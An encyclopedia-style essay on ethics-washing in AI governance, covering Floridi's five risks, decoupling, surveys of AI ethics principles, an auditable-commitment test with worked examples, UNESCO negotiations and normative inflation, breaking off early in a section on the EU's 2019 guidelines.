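# Ethics-washing in AI governance

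## What ethics-washing means and how to test for it

Ethics-washing means presenting ethical commitments or oversight that suggest restraint while leaving conduct largely unchanged, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In artificial intelligence, it usually involves published principles, advisory boards, in-house ethicists and voluntary promises. Critics usually accuse the companies that build AI systems, but they have accused public bodies too. Ethics-washing matters because much of AI governance has consisted of soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and declarations that no court or regulator can enforce, so a voluntary commitment may be the only restraint on a developer.

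Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who directed a programme on AI and equality at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit, raised the worry in *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset of AI and Technology Governance* in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. They wrote that generative models were effectively ungoverned apart from some rather flimsy industry guidelines, standards and codes of practice. They feared "governance invisibility cloaks", guidelines that appear to deal with an ethical problem but obscure it and let people ignore or bypass it. This is a stronger complaint than saying that guidelines are weak and leave a problem where it was. Guidelines of this kind make the problem harder to see, because a company can answer any question about it by pointing to them.

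*Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021) describes ethics-washing as creating a "superficially reassuring but illusory sense" that someone is dealing with the ethical issues, to justify pressing forward with systems that deepen existing patterns. The paper focuses less on outright lying than on people who attend to some aspects of ethics and skip more fundamental ones, or who examine a system's development and deployment when many of its problems arose earlier, in research and design.

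### From greenwashing to machinewashing

The suffix "-washing" comes from environmental politics. Jay Westerveld, a biologist, coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake without mentioning the savings on laundry, as Seele and Schultz recount in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022). Reusing towels does save water, but the hotels gave a misleading picture of their motives. The same ambiguity complicates the later debate about ethics-washing.

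*Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk that the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner argues that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology had taken up ethics as the easy option, and that industry self-regulation had returned under a nobler name. His example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for this.

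Within a year the charge had spread. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made it against the group's own guidelines in April 2019. The same year, researchers from the MIT Media Lab wrote in the *Boston Globe* of "machinewashing", meaning publicity campaigns that create an illusion of positive change with nothing verifiable behind it. Seele and Schultz also trace that word to Wagner, but Wagner's chapter uses only "ethics-washing". They define machinewashing as a strategy of misleading behaviour about ethical AI, through words, images, omissions or the algorithm itself. They think it goes beyond greenwashing because organisations can also use it to lobby covertly against stricter rules.

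*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) applies the term "AI washing" to organisations that misrepresent their use of AI to profit from the hype. For example, a firm that sells a simple spreadsheet formula as "AI-powered" overstates how much AI the product contains, but may make no ethical claim. Some writers use "AI washing" as a synonym for ethics-washing, but it is more useful to keep the terms distinct.

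### Floridi's five risks

The most widely used classification comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) describes five "malpractices", or ways in which the move from principles to practice goes wrong. In the table, the examples of the advisory group, the exported training data and the gig workers are based on cases that Floridi mentions; the other two are invented.

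| Risk | What the actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Picks and adapts principles from the many on offer to fit what it already does | A lender that cannot explain its credit model adopts a code with nothing in it about explanation |
| Ethics bluewashing | Makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to appear more ethical than it is | A company advertises an advisory group that has no powers |
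| Ethics lobbying | Exploits ethics to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary law | A trade body offers a voluntary code a week before a vote and asks legislators to wait |
| Ethics dumping | Exports research that would be unacceptable at home, then imports the results | A European firm trains face recognition on personal data in a country with weaker privacy law and sells the product in the EU |
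| Ethics shirking | Does less ethical work wherever it wrongly believes such work brings a lower return | A delivery platform looks after its office staff and neglects its gig workers |

Bluewashing is the closest to ethics-washing as defined above; Floridi chose blue only to distinguish it from greenwashing. It combines easily with shopping, as when a company picks the principles that best match its current practice, publicises them widely, and presents its products as ethical without having improved anything. Companies can also use a display of ethics for lobbying, but dumping and shirking don't require one.

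Floridi still sees a use for self-regulation where no law yet exists, where a law needs ethical interpretation, or where something is legal but a company ought not to do it. Part of the harm of ethics lobbying is that the mere suspicion of it discredits honest self-regulation. Floridi proposes countering bluewashing with public evidence, education, and eventually metrics and certification. The proposed remedy for ethics shopping is a shared public standard. Floridi recommends the EU guidelines that Metzinger denounced, while disclosing membership of the group that wrote them.

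### Decoupling

Floridi's list names the malpractices but doesn't explain why they are so common, even among people who mean well. Sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation in a 1977 essay on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organisations adopt many of their policies and offices because the society around them considers these proper. A hospital or school that lacks them looks negligent and loses support. But the proper structures often interfere with daily work or contradict one another, so the organisation keeps them without making the work conform to them. Managers leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal policy from daily practice decoupling.

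In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but never carries it out. For example, a company announces that an ethics board reviews every product, but the board never meets. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve its purpose. For example, the board meets every month and reviews every product, but the products harm people as much as before.

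The distinction matters for AI because an honest inspection can miss means–ends decoupling. Elettra Bietti (2021) describes a fitting case in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. A company may work hard to make face recognition accurate on black faces, yet the more serious question is whether its customers use the system in settings where it can harm black people. Engineers could fully meet the accuracy target without addressing that question. Lauren Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, in which firms respond to a law with visible offices and reports, extends this reasoning to binding rules.

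Decoupling is hard to observe from outside. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) describe something very similar, in which ethics is confined to communications such as values pages and principles, while product plans, release dates and partnerships shape the real decisions. Their evidence is a study of vocabulary at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from December 2015 to July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, 16 contained any form of the word "ethics". In 2024, the peak year, the word appeared 7 times, compared with 687 for "safe" and its variants and 386 for "risk". Of the 52 research posts the company had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text.

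Those figures show a choice of words and perhaps a narrowing of subject. They cannot establish decoupling, which would require comparing the documents with product decisions. Whether a company labels a promise "safety" or "ethics" does not show whether it keeps that promise.

### The dispute over intent

Several writers define ethics-washing as an act of bad faith. Yang and Du (2025), in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*, require two elements: a hypocritical motive and a false result. In their account, a company faces an ethical problem, takes an action that does not solve it, and uses misleading information to present the action as one that does. Neither the real action nor the advertised one is what the problem required. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, also defines the practice by its purpose, saying that companies embrace the language of ethics to defuse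 criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. The technologist Robin Berjon treats washing as intentionally malicious too, and coins a separate word, "ethicswishing", for people who sincerely believe that good intentions and a grasp of technology are enough.

Others judge ethics-washing by its effect. Wilfley and colleagues apply the label wherever ethics becomes a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint, regardless of intent. Bietti grants that the intentions behind corporate ethics programmes may be good but argues that the practices are still too limited and opportunistic.

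One argument for requiring intent is that "washing" is an accusation, and it seems unfair to level it at an under-resourced team that tried and failed. The remedy also differs, since a confused company may need better methods, whereas a deceitful one needs exposure or a penalty. But motives are hardest for outsiders to see, and in an organisation it is often unclear whose motives should count. Yang and Du themselves cite Microsoft's ethics and society team, which the company disbanded in 2023. Members of the team told reporters that leaders under competitive pressure had lost patience with long-term ethical questions. The staff and the executive who hired them may all have been sincere. A definition that requires intent to deceive would leave such a case undecided unless internal evidence of motives leaked.

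Effect is therefore a better threshold for ethics-washing than deceit, which should count as an aggravating factor where the evidence supports it. This threshold will cover more companies, so it needs stricter criteria for clearing them.

### Ethics bashing, and what would refute the charge

Bietti is mainly concerned with critics who conclude from "this company is misusing ethics" that "ethics is useless". This inference, called ethics bashing, rests on three mistakes. The first is to treat ethics and law as rival tools, as when the jurist Paul Nemitz asks which problems of AI society can be left to ethics and which need enforceable rules. Bietti answers, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that people draw on moral commitments when they write, interpret and apply law, so no one can choose law instead of moral reasoning. The second is to confuse ethics with the self-interested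 politics of corporate boards. The third is to oppose "ethics" to "social justice", when an ethics that ignored structural inequality would be bad ethics.

Bietti still concludes, by moral argument, that corporate ethics efforts are by and large wrong. A critic who calls a powerless advisory board a sham is also making a moral judgment. The human-rights expert Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics", but on Bietti's view he would have had to draw on ethics to explain why.

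Gijs van Maanen, who writes on data ethics, accepts that ethics as an activity is different from a company's use of it. But he asks why ethics was so easy to misuse, which Bietti's defence leaves open. He argues that the dominant way of doing ethics, drafting principles and frameworks, lends itself to abuse because a list of principles is general, detached from any particular practice, and easy to adopt. He draws on the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds but usually agreed about what to do in specific cases. They disagreed when they turned to the principles behind their answers.

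Van Maanen would therefore start with a concrete practice and ask who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when to act, and what makes the arrangement seem legitimate. He adapts these questions from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss and adds one of his own, about whom to act with. He would also replace the label "ethics" with "politics", which he thinks would be harder for a publicity department to co-opt.

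One reply follows from Bietti's argument, since someone who asks who benefits must still say why that distribution is wrong, and this takes moral reasoning under whatever name. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) reply differently in *Constructing a Mutually Supportive Interface between Ethics and Regulation*. They agree that ethical approaches risk becoming mere tools for avoiding regulation, but would address the risk by settling how those approaches relate to existing law. Van Maanen objects that this makes the relationship too harmonious and leaves little room for rejecting a technology outright, without recommending improvements, when that is the right response. His point about principles seems stronger than his point about the label, which is doubtful because a company could hold a "stakeholder politics" forum as easily as an ethics one.

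The bashing problem also matters in practice, because an accusation of ethics-washing is weak if no evidence could refute it. Tafani's *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* treats such narratives in themselves as ethics-washing, a way to escape regulation and carry on with business as usual. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a Biopolitical Philosophy blog post, dismisses as naïve the idea that "techno-capitalists" have any legitimate interest in ethics, and holds that the ethicists they hire typically rubber-stamp projects. Either view may be right about many cases. But someone who applies it without exception will take any evidence as confirmation, reading the lack of an ethics board as indifference and the presence of one as ethics-washing.

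The definition has two parts, an appearance of restraint and conduct that stays largely the same, and a company can rebut the charge by disproving either. It can show that it never suggested restraint, because it openly said that its guidelines were aspirations and that it might depart from them. Or it can show that the commitment changed what it did. The best evidence is a decision that involved a sacrifice, such as delaying a product, turning down a contract or withdrawing a feature, with records from the time showing that the commitment was the reason. Cancelling a product that was already losing money is weak evidence.

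Conduct may also stay the same because a company already behaved well and then wrote down what it was doing, which misleads nobody. An independent check of conduct against the text is useful evidence in that case. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check as a structured process in which an auditor compares an organisation's or system's past or present behaviour with relevant principles. Unlike publishing a code, an audit requires the organisation to demonstrate that it adheres to a baseline set beforehand. The auditor may examine the reasoning behind decisions, the source code, or the effects on people. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that an audit is only as good as the values it starts from. A company that picked its principles because they were undemanding can therefore pass.

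If ethics-washing is judged by its effect, a company's sincerity does not refute the charge. Large ethics budgets and the number of ethicists employed don't refute it either, because they show that the company spent money on ethics, but not whether the spending changed a decision.

### Five questions

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious, or "thick", ethical approaches from thin ones: early and regular involvement of the people affected, independent external oversight, openness about how and why decisions were made, a stable and justified list of standards, a guarantee that ethics does not replace fundamental rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law. These criteria are good for setting up a scheme but less useful for checking later whether a company kept its word, and none of them covers what happens if it did not.

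The following test combines Wagner's points on oversight, openness and stable standards with the focus on evidence in work on auditing. No single author proposed it in this form.

1. **Could an outsider detect a breach?** A principle such as "AI should be fair" names no measure, threshold or responsible person, so no particular event would count as breaking it.
2. **Who holds the evidence?** A precise promise is of little use to outsiders if only the company can see the data that would show a breach.
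3. **Who can stop a decision?** Advising, reviewing and being consulted are different from having the power to block a release.
4. **What follows a breach?** The answer might be a fine, a lost contract, a public finding, or nothing.
5. **Who can change the text?** A company that can rewrite a commitment overnight can avoid ever breaking it.

The first two questions together determine whether a commitment is auditable, meaning that someone independent can tell whether the company kept it. Bad answers do not prove ethics-washing, because a company might keep a vague promise even though nobody outside it can confirm that.

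Halden, an invented company, sells insurers software that scores claims for signs of fraud. Its entire policy reads: "We are committed to fairness. Our Responsible AI Council reviews all high-risk products before release. We will not supply our technology where it could cause unacceptable harm."

An outsider could show that Halden had broken only the policy's second sentence, and only if a product went on sale with no review at all. The policy gives no measure of "fairness", and Halden decides for itself which products are high-risk and which harms are unacceptable. It also holds all the evidence, including the scores, the council's minutes and the record of which flagged claims turned out to be honest. The policy gives the council no power to block a release and attaches no consequence to a breach, and Halden can edit the page whenever it likes. If the council met before every launch and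 never altered a product, Halden would have kept its one checkable promise, and a policyholder would have no way to learn that the reviews had changed nothing.

Suppose Halden rewrote the policy to promise that it will withdraw the software within thirty days if honest claimants over 65 are more than 1.2 times as likely as younger ones to be flagged for fraud. An outside auditor with access to the scores and outcomes publishes this ratio every quarter. Insurers can cancel and recover their fees if Halden misses the deadline, and no amendment takes effect for a year. Each question now has a definite answer, but two of the answers are still uncomfortable. Halden must withdraw its own product, and the insurers receive compensation while the people wrongly accused get nothing. The new policy could also fail in the way Bromley and Powell described, because software that accused honest claimants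 of every age at the same high rate would still meet the target.

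## The wave of AI ethics principles and why they are hard to audit

Most documents on AI ethics consist of general principles. Organisations began to publish them in large numbers around 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and the rest came from universities, professional associations, international bodies and others. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34. None came from an individual African or South American country.

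No register of AI ethics documents existed, so Jobin and colleagues checked four web pages that listed some, ran six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", and followed up references. They searched until 23 April 2019. They included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and acknowledge that the sample may over-represent English documents. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

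| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the things that issuers meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code; explaining decisions in plain language; admitting a system's limitations; disclosing investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Reducing bias; respecting diversity; letting people appeal; sharing the benefits of AI |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Preventing discrimination, bodily injury, hacking or the loss of skills |
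| Responsibility | 60 | Settling legal liability in advance; acting with integrity; blowing the whistle |
| Privacy | 47 | Collecting less data; securing it better; passing new laws |

A bank that publishes a page about its use of data and a bank that opens its source code to inspectors would both count towards the 73. A high count therefore shows that many issuers used related words, but is much weaker evidence of what they were willing to do. The details also varied with the issuer's interests. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions were proposed mostly by companies. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias.

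Issuers seldom defined responsibility, and they assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer to who should enforce the principles, or which should prevail when two conflict. For example, a developer may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but giving people more control over their personal data lets them withhold records the developer wants.

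### What other reviewers found, and what was missing

Reviewers who chose their documents differently found largely the same themes. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents in 2020 and grouped their contents into eight themes, including privacy, accountability, fairness and human control of technology. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, searched academic databases and the web for documents no more than five years old and kept the 21 that mattered most in international debate. The journal version, Hagendorff (2020), covers 22.

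Hagendorff counted an issue only if a document gave it at least a paragraph, except in very brief documents. In the 2019 version of the paper, privacy, accountability and fairness were each counted in 17 of the 21 documents. The documents ranged from 75 words, for Microsoft's principles, to more than 108,000, for a set from the engineers' association IEEE.

Hagendorff noticed that the issues covered most often were those for which engineers had found technical fixes, or could. Several companies, for instance, already offered software that tests models for bias. Issues that affect a company's organisation or costs appeared less often. Two documents covered protection for whistleblowers, and one covered the hidden resources and labour behind AI, such as energy and low-paid data labelling. None discussed industry funding of university research. Claims about omissions need some care, because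 Hagendorff also reports that no document discussed existential threats, yet the Asilomar principles, which were in the sample, call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

*The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, 2022) summarises a review of 47 guidelines that Attard-Frost wrote with Andrés De los Ríos and Deneille Walters. Its main finding is that the guidelines neglect business practices. The review examined how far they applied four familiar principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) to the way a company funds, staffs, markets and sells AI, as well as to its algorithms. It found eleven relevant themes, including fair competition, outside oversight and the conditions under which a company may keep information secret, but the guidelines focused mostly on technical matters such as a system's input data and categories.

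Attard-Frost mentions Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two researchers on its ethical AI team, as an example of what this misses. A guideline about biased outputs does not stop a manager from firing the person who finds them. A company can endorse most of these documents without reconsidering its budgets, sales targets or release dates, which largely determine what it builds.

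New documents and reviews continue to appear. *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) examined 47 international texts and again found an emerging consensus, this time on safety, fairness and being "human-centric". Reviewers have mainly looked for common ground, as *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* points out, and they were likely to find it under such broad headings.

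### The comparison with medicine

The AI principles that reviewers keep finding resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. This resemblance lends them some credibility, because medicine has long put its principles to use. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this credibility is undeserved, because medical principles depend on four supports that AI development lacks.

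One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors broadly share the goal of the patient's health. They also owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Someone who builds a system for scoring insurance claims works for a company whose main fiduciary duties are to its shareholders, and the claimants may want the opposite of what the insurer wants. Hospitals face financial pressure too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation protects their patients.

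Medicine also has a long professional history, in which doctors and lawmakers have set norms in response to failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847, and the code now includes detailed opinions on many practices. The main computing associations have shorter, more theoretical codes. Developers also find it harder to learn from failure, because they may never meet the people their systems harm and can rarely trace the harm to one person's decision.

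AI developers also had no proven methods for getting from a principle to a decision. A doctor who is unsure about a patient's consent rarely reasons directly from "autonomy", because hospital policies, review committees and earlier cases have already established much of what the principle requires in practice. AI developers would have to turn a principle into a norm for a type of system, then turn that norm into a requirement for a particular product. Each step involves a new moral choice that agreement on the original principle does not justify.

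Finally, accountability supports ethical principles in medicine, because a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, take up Mittelstadt's comparison and point out that software engineers need no licence and that their professional associations cannot stop anyone from working.

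These gaps explain why agreement on principles is weak evidence of restraint. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which people can sincerely and reasonably understand in conflicting ways. A retailer, a trade union and a police force can all endorse fairness because endorsing the word alone does not require any of them to give anything up. Their disagreement becomes clear when someone has to specify what fairness requires of a particular product. In AI that person is usually the developer, who can choose the least demanding meaning without risking the loss of a licence.

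Medicine is not a perfect model. Mittelstadt admits that its codes have not prevented all negligence, and Corrêa and colleagues note that philosophers such as Norman Daniels have criticised the reliance on principles in medicine. The argument also does not show that AI development must stay as it was in 2019. Mittelstadt accepts that AI principles would count as a success if they led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. But the evidence of restraint would then be the regulation and its enforcement.

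### A hiring tool that is both fair and unfair

A company can keep and break the same principle at once. For example, an employer promises that its hiring tool will "be fair". One hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The tool selects every qualified applicant and nobody else.

The tool gives equally qualified people the same result whichever group they belong to, but it selects 50% of group A and only 20% of group B. The employer can therefore call it fair and a critic can call it unfair without either making an arithmetic mistake.

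Better engineering would not help, because the tool already makes no errors. To select equal shares, the employer would have to turn away 30 qualified people from group A, accept 30 unqualified people from group B, or do some of each. The conflict also arises with imperfect tools. Suppose that a tool selects a share *t* of the qualified applicants and a share *f* of the unqualified ones, and that these shares are the same in both groups. If *q* is the proportion of a group that is qualified, the tool selects this share of the group:

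*q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

The gap between the two groups is then (0.5 − 0.2) × (*t* − *f*). It disappears only if *t* equals *f*, which would mean that the tool picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and so is no better than a lottery.

Which kind of fairness matters more depends on facts that are not in the figures. If "qualified" means holding a licence that the job legally requires, there is a strong case for treating all licence-holders alike and accepting the gap. If it means resembling employees whom biased managers hired in the past, the tool may be overlooking capable people in group B, and the gap is a warning sign. A promise to "be fair" does not specify which kind of fairness applies, so an outsider could never show that the employer had broken it.

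The employer could replace them with a rule such as this:

> Twice a year, an outside auditor will give a work test to a random sample of applicants, including people the tool rejected. The markers will not know an applicant's group or the tool's decision. The auditor will use the results to estimate the share of each group's qualified applicants that the tool selected, and will publish the estimates. If one group's share is less than 90% of the other's, the head of recruitment must withdraw the tool within ten days, and the employer must offer everyone it rejected in that period a new assessment by a person.

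The rule has a measure, a threshold, evidence that the employer does not control, a responsible person and a consequence. Testing rejected applicants is essential because an employer normally doesn't learn how well they would have done. The error-free tool passes because it selects every qualified applicant in both groups. It would have failed a rule about overall selection rates, because 20% divided by 50% is only 0.4. New York City's law on hiring tools also uses this type of ratio.

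The new wording publicly commits the employer to one meaning of fairness, so people who prefer another can say exactly what they object to. It does not prove that the tool is fair in every sense. Small numbers also make the audit harder. If group B had only 20 qualified applicants, the tool would fail the rule if it missed three of them, which might be bad luck, so the auditor would need to combine results from several hiring rounds.

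### Testing a code of ethics on developers

A principle that nobody can audit might still work by influencing the people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing. The ACM says it intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions.

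The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and told the other half that the backbone was the ACM code, showing them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read short descriptions of eleven dilemmas and, for each, either chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an official test.

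Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not. The researchers' university quoted Murphy-Hill as saying they "were unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions (NC State, 2018).

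Hagendorff goes beyond the study's evidence in concluding that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero". In a vignette about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who did not. With groups this small, the gap would have to be about 24 percentage points to be statistically significant even in a simple test, and the researchers rightly used a stricter standard because they were testing eleven vignettes. They could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

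The comparison group had also been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people said they would do, with only two actions to choose from. Participants saw the code briefly, without training or any prospect of enforcement. These conditions are unlike those of medical ethics but fairly close to those of a principles page on a company website.

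When the researchers asked the students afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that discusses software research, cautions that the sample was very small. Knowledge of the scandal was also not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

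Studies of ethics codes in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a study of business students. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues suggests why the results differ. After controlling for other features of the workplace, it found that enforcing a code affected unethical choices, while merely having one made no detectable difference.

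### Are the principles useless?

Luke Munn, a technology researcher, argued in 2022 that AI principles are useless. He called them meaningless because people dispute their terms and struggle to apply them, isolated because the industry and engineering education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. He also thought they do harm by drawing money and effort away from more effective work such as auditing.

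A study by Vakkuri and colleagues, which Corrêa and colleagues describe, supports the charge of isolation. The researchers interviewed staff at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. Developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. When asked about responsibility, one said their responsibility was to keep the project on schedule. Three companies are too few to represent an industry, but the researchers chose healthcare because they expected it to take ethics more seriously than most fields.

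Defenders of ethics blame how people have used it. Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues argued in 2020 that ethics has real power, but that little of it is used in AI ethics. Corrêa and colleagues agree that ethics should not serve as a soft version of the law, and want regulation and better training for developers alongside ethics. Technology workers also seem to want guidance. *The emperor is naked* (Vică, Voinea and Uszkai, 2021) cites a survey in which 79% of them wanted more practical help with ethical problems.

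Hagendorff thinks ethicists could provide such help if they worked on technical details. He points to a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that every training dataset should come with a standard datasheet recording how its creators collected the data, what it contains and what they intended it for. An outsider can check whether a datasheet exists and whether its contents are true, but no one can check a principle like "be transparent" in this way.

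A different defence is that principles prepare the way for law. Floridi writes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that decades of non-binding frameworks shaped the European Union's data protection law, and that its AI Act drew on earlier ethics guidelines. He also accepts that campaigners can use the language of unenforced principles to hold companies to account, including in court, but denies that this amounts to governance.

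If principles have contributed to laws and working tools, "useless" is too strong. But Munn has the better case on whether principles restrain companies now. A law that may follow in ten years does not restrain a company that publishes principles today, and none of these defences includes evidence that the principles limit its conduct in the meantime.

### UNESCO and "moral diplomacy"

Governments have produced AI ethics principles as readily as companies. On 23 November 2021 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls it the first multilateral agreement on AI ethics and counts all 194 member states as committed to it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. Implementation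 of the UNESCO Recommendation is voluntary (OECD, 2026).

Experts nominated by governments negotiated the draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records about 300 participants, who represented 102 member states and 49 observers. One participant co-wrote *The emperor is naked*, which analyses the April session. The draft had 141 articles, and governments had submitted almost 1,000 pages of comments. Delegates spent nearly a whole day on an article about trade-offs between values, partly because "trade-off" means different things in different disciplines. They also argued over whether the document's norms should come only from human rights law. Some who thought they should dismissed the appeal to ethics as ethics-washing.

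Vică and colleagues compare the session with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's conditions for a fair discussion, in which people use words in the same sense and only the strength of an argument counts. Everyone could speak, but Vică and colleagues think many delegates supported or blocked wording for political reasons. They call this "moral diplomacy", the use of moral language to advance forms of technology that serve economic and political interests. They prefer the term to "ethics-washing" because critics who accuse companies of it tend to assume that states would do better.

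The account is first-hand, but it covers only one week, seven months before UNESCO adopted the text, so it cannot show what governments did with the result. Habermas's conditions are an ideal, and hardly any international negotiation would meet them. The quarrel over trade-offs could even count against Vică and colleagues' reading, since a government that expected the text to change nothing had little reason to spend a day on one article, unless it was defending its prestige. They are more convincing about the rule that the draft could advance only by consensus. Delegates who must all agree will tend to remove whatever would constrain one of them, and Vică and colleagues observe that the draft contained nothing about power relationships around AI.

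### Normative inflation

International declarations have multiplied since then. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, further statements followed in Seoul and Paris, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration in 2026. Floridi calls this "normative inflation". Just as money buys less when a central bank prints more of it without any increase in goods, each declaration has less influence on what people do when governments issue more of them without any increase in their capacity to enforce them.

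Floridi compares this to the boy who cried wolf, except that the wolf is real every time. People stop responding because they have learned that no action will follow the warning. The public assumes someone is in charge, campaigners use up their time on advisory panels, and politicians can answer demands for a law by pointing to the process already under way. Kaspersen and Wallach's governance invisibility cloak would work in much the same way internationally.

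Floridi does not condemn all soft law. He distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which leads step by step to binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which replaces them. He lists four signs that a text is iterative: a sunset clause or review mechanism, a timetable for a binding successor, specific duties for identifiable actors, and an obligation to monitor or report. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and Floridi puts UNESCO's Recommendation in that category.

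This criticism looks too harsh, at least on monitoring. UNESCO says that the Recommendation includes chapters on monitoring and evaluation, along with a Readiness Assessment for countries and an Ethical Impact Assessment. These tools still fall well short of an audit. A government can use a readiness assessment to find out which laws and skills it lacks, but a citizen could not use one to show that a ministry or company had broken a principle.

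Floridi's broader claim, that each new declaration weakens the rest, rests mostly on analogy. He cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings when nothing followed, and the failure of the digital industry's self-regulation between 2004 and 2019, in which he took part as an adviser. He does not measure whether officials or companies take AI declarations less seriously than they used to. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The obvious place to look for that evidence is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, after several years of non-binding principles.

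## The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and whether soft law delays legislation

The European Union published prominent AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and adopted a binding law on AI in 2024. Its experience is therefore a useful test of whether soft law prepares the way for legislation, as Floridi argues, or delays it, as many critics of ethics-washing fear.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019.

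### The expert group and its seven requirements

The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises these roughly as follows:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system.
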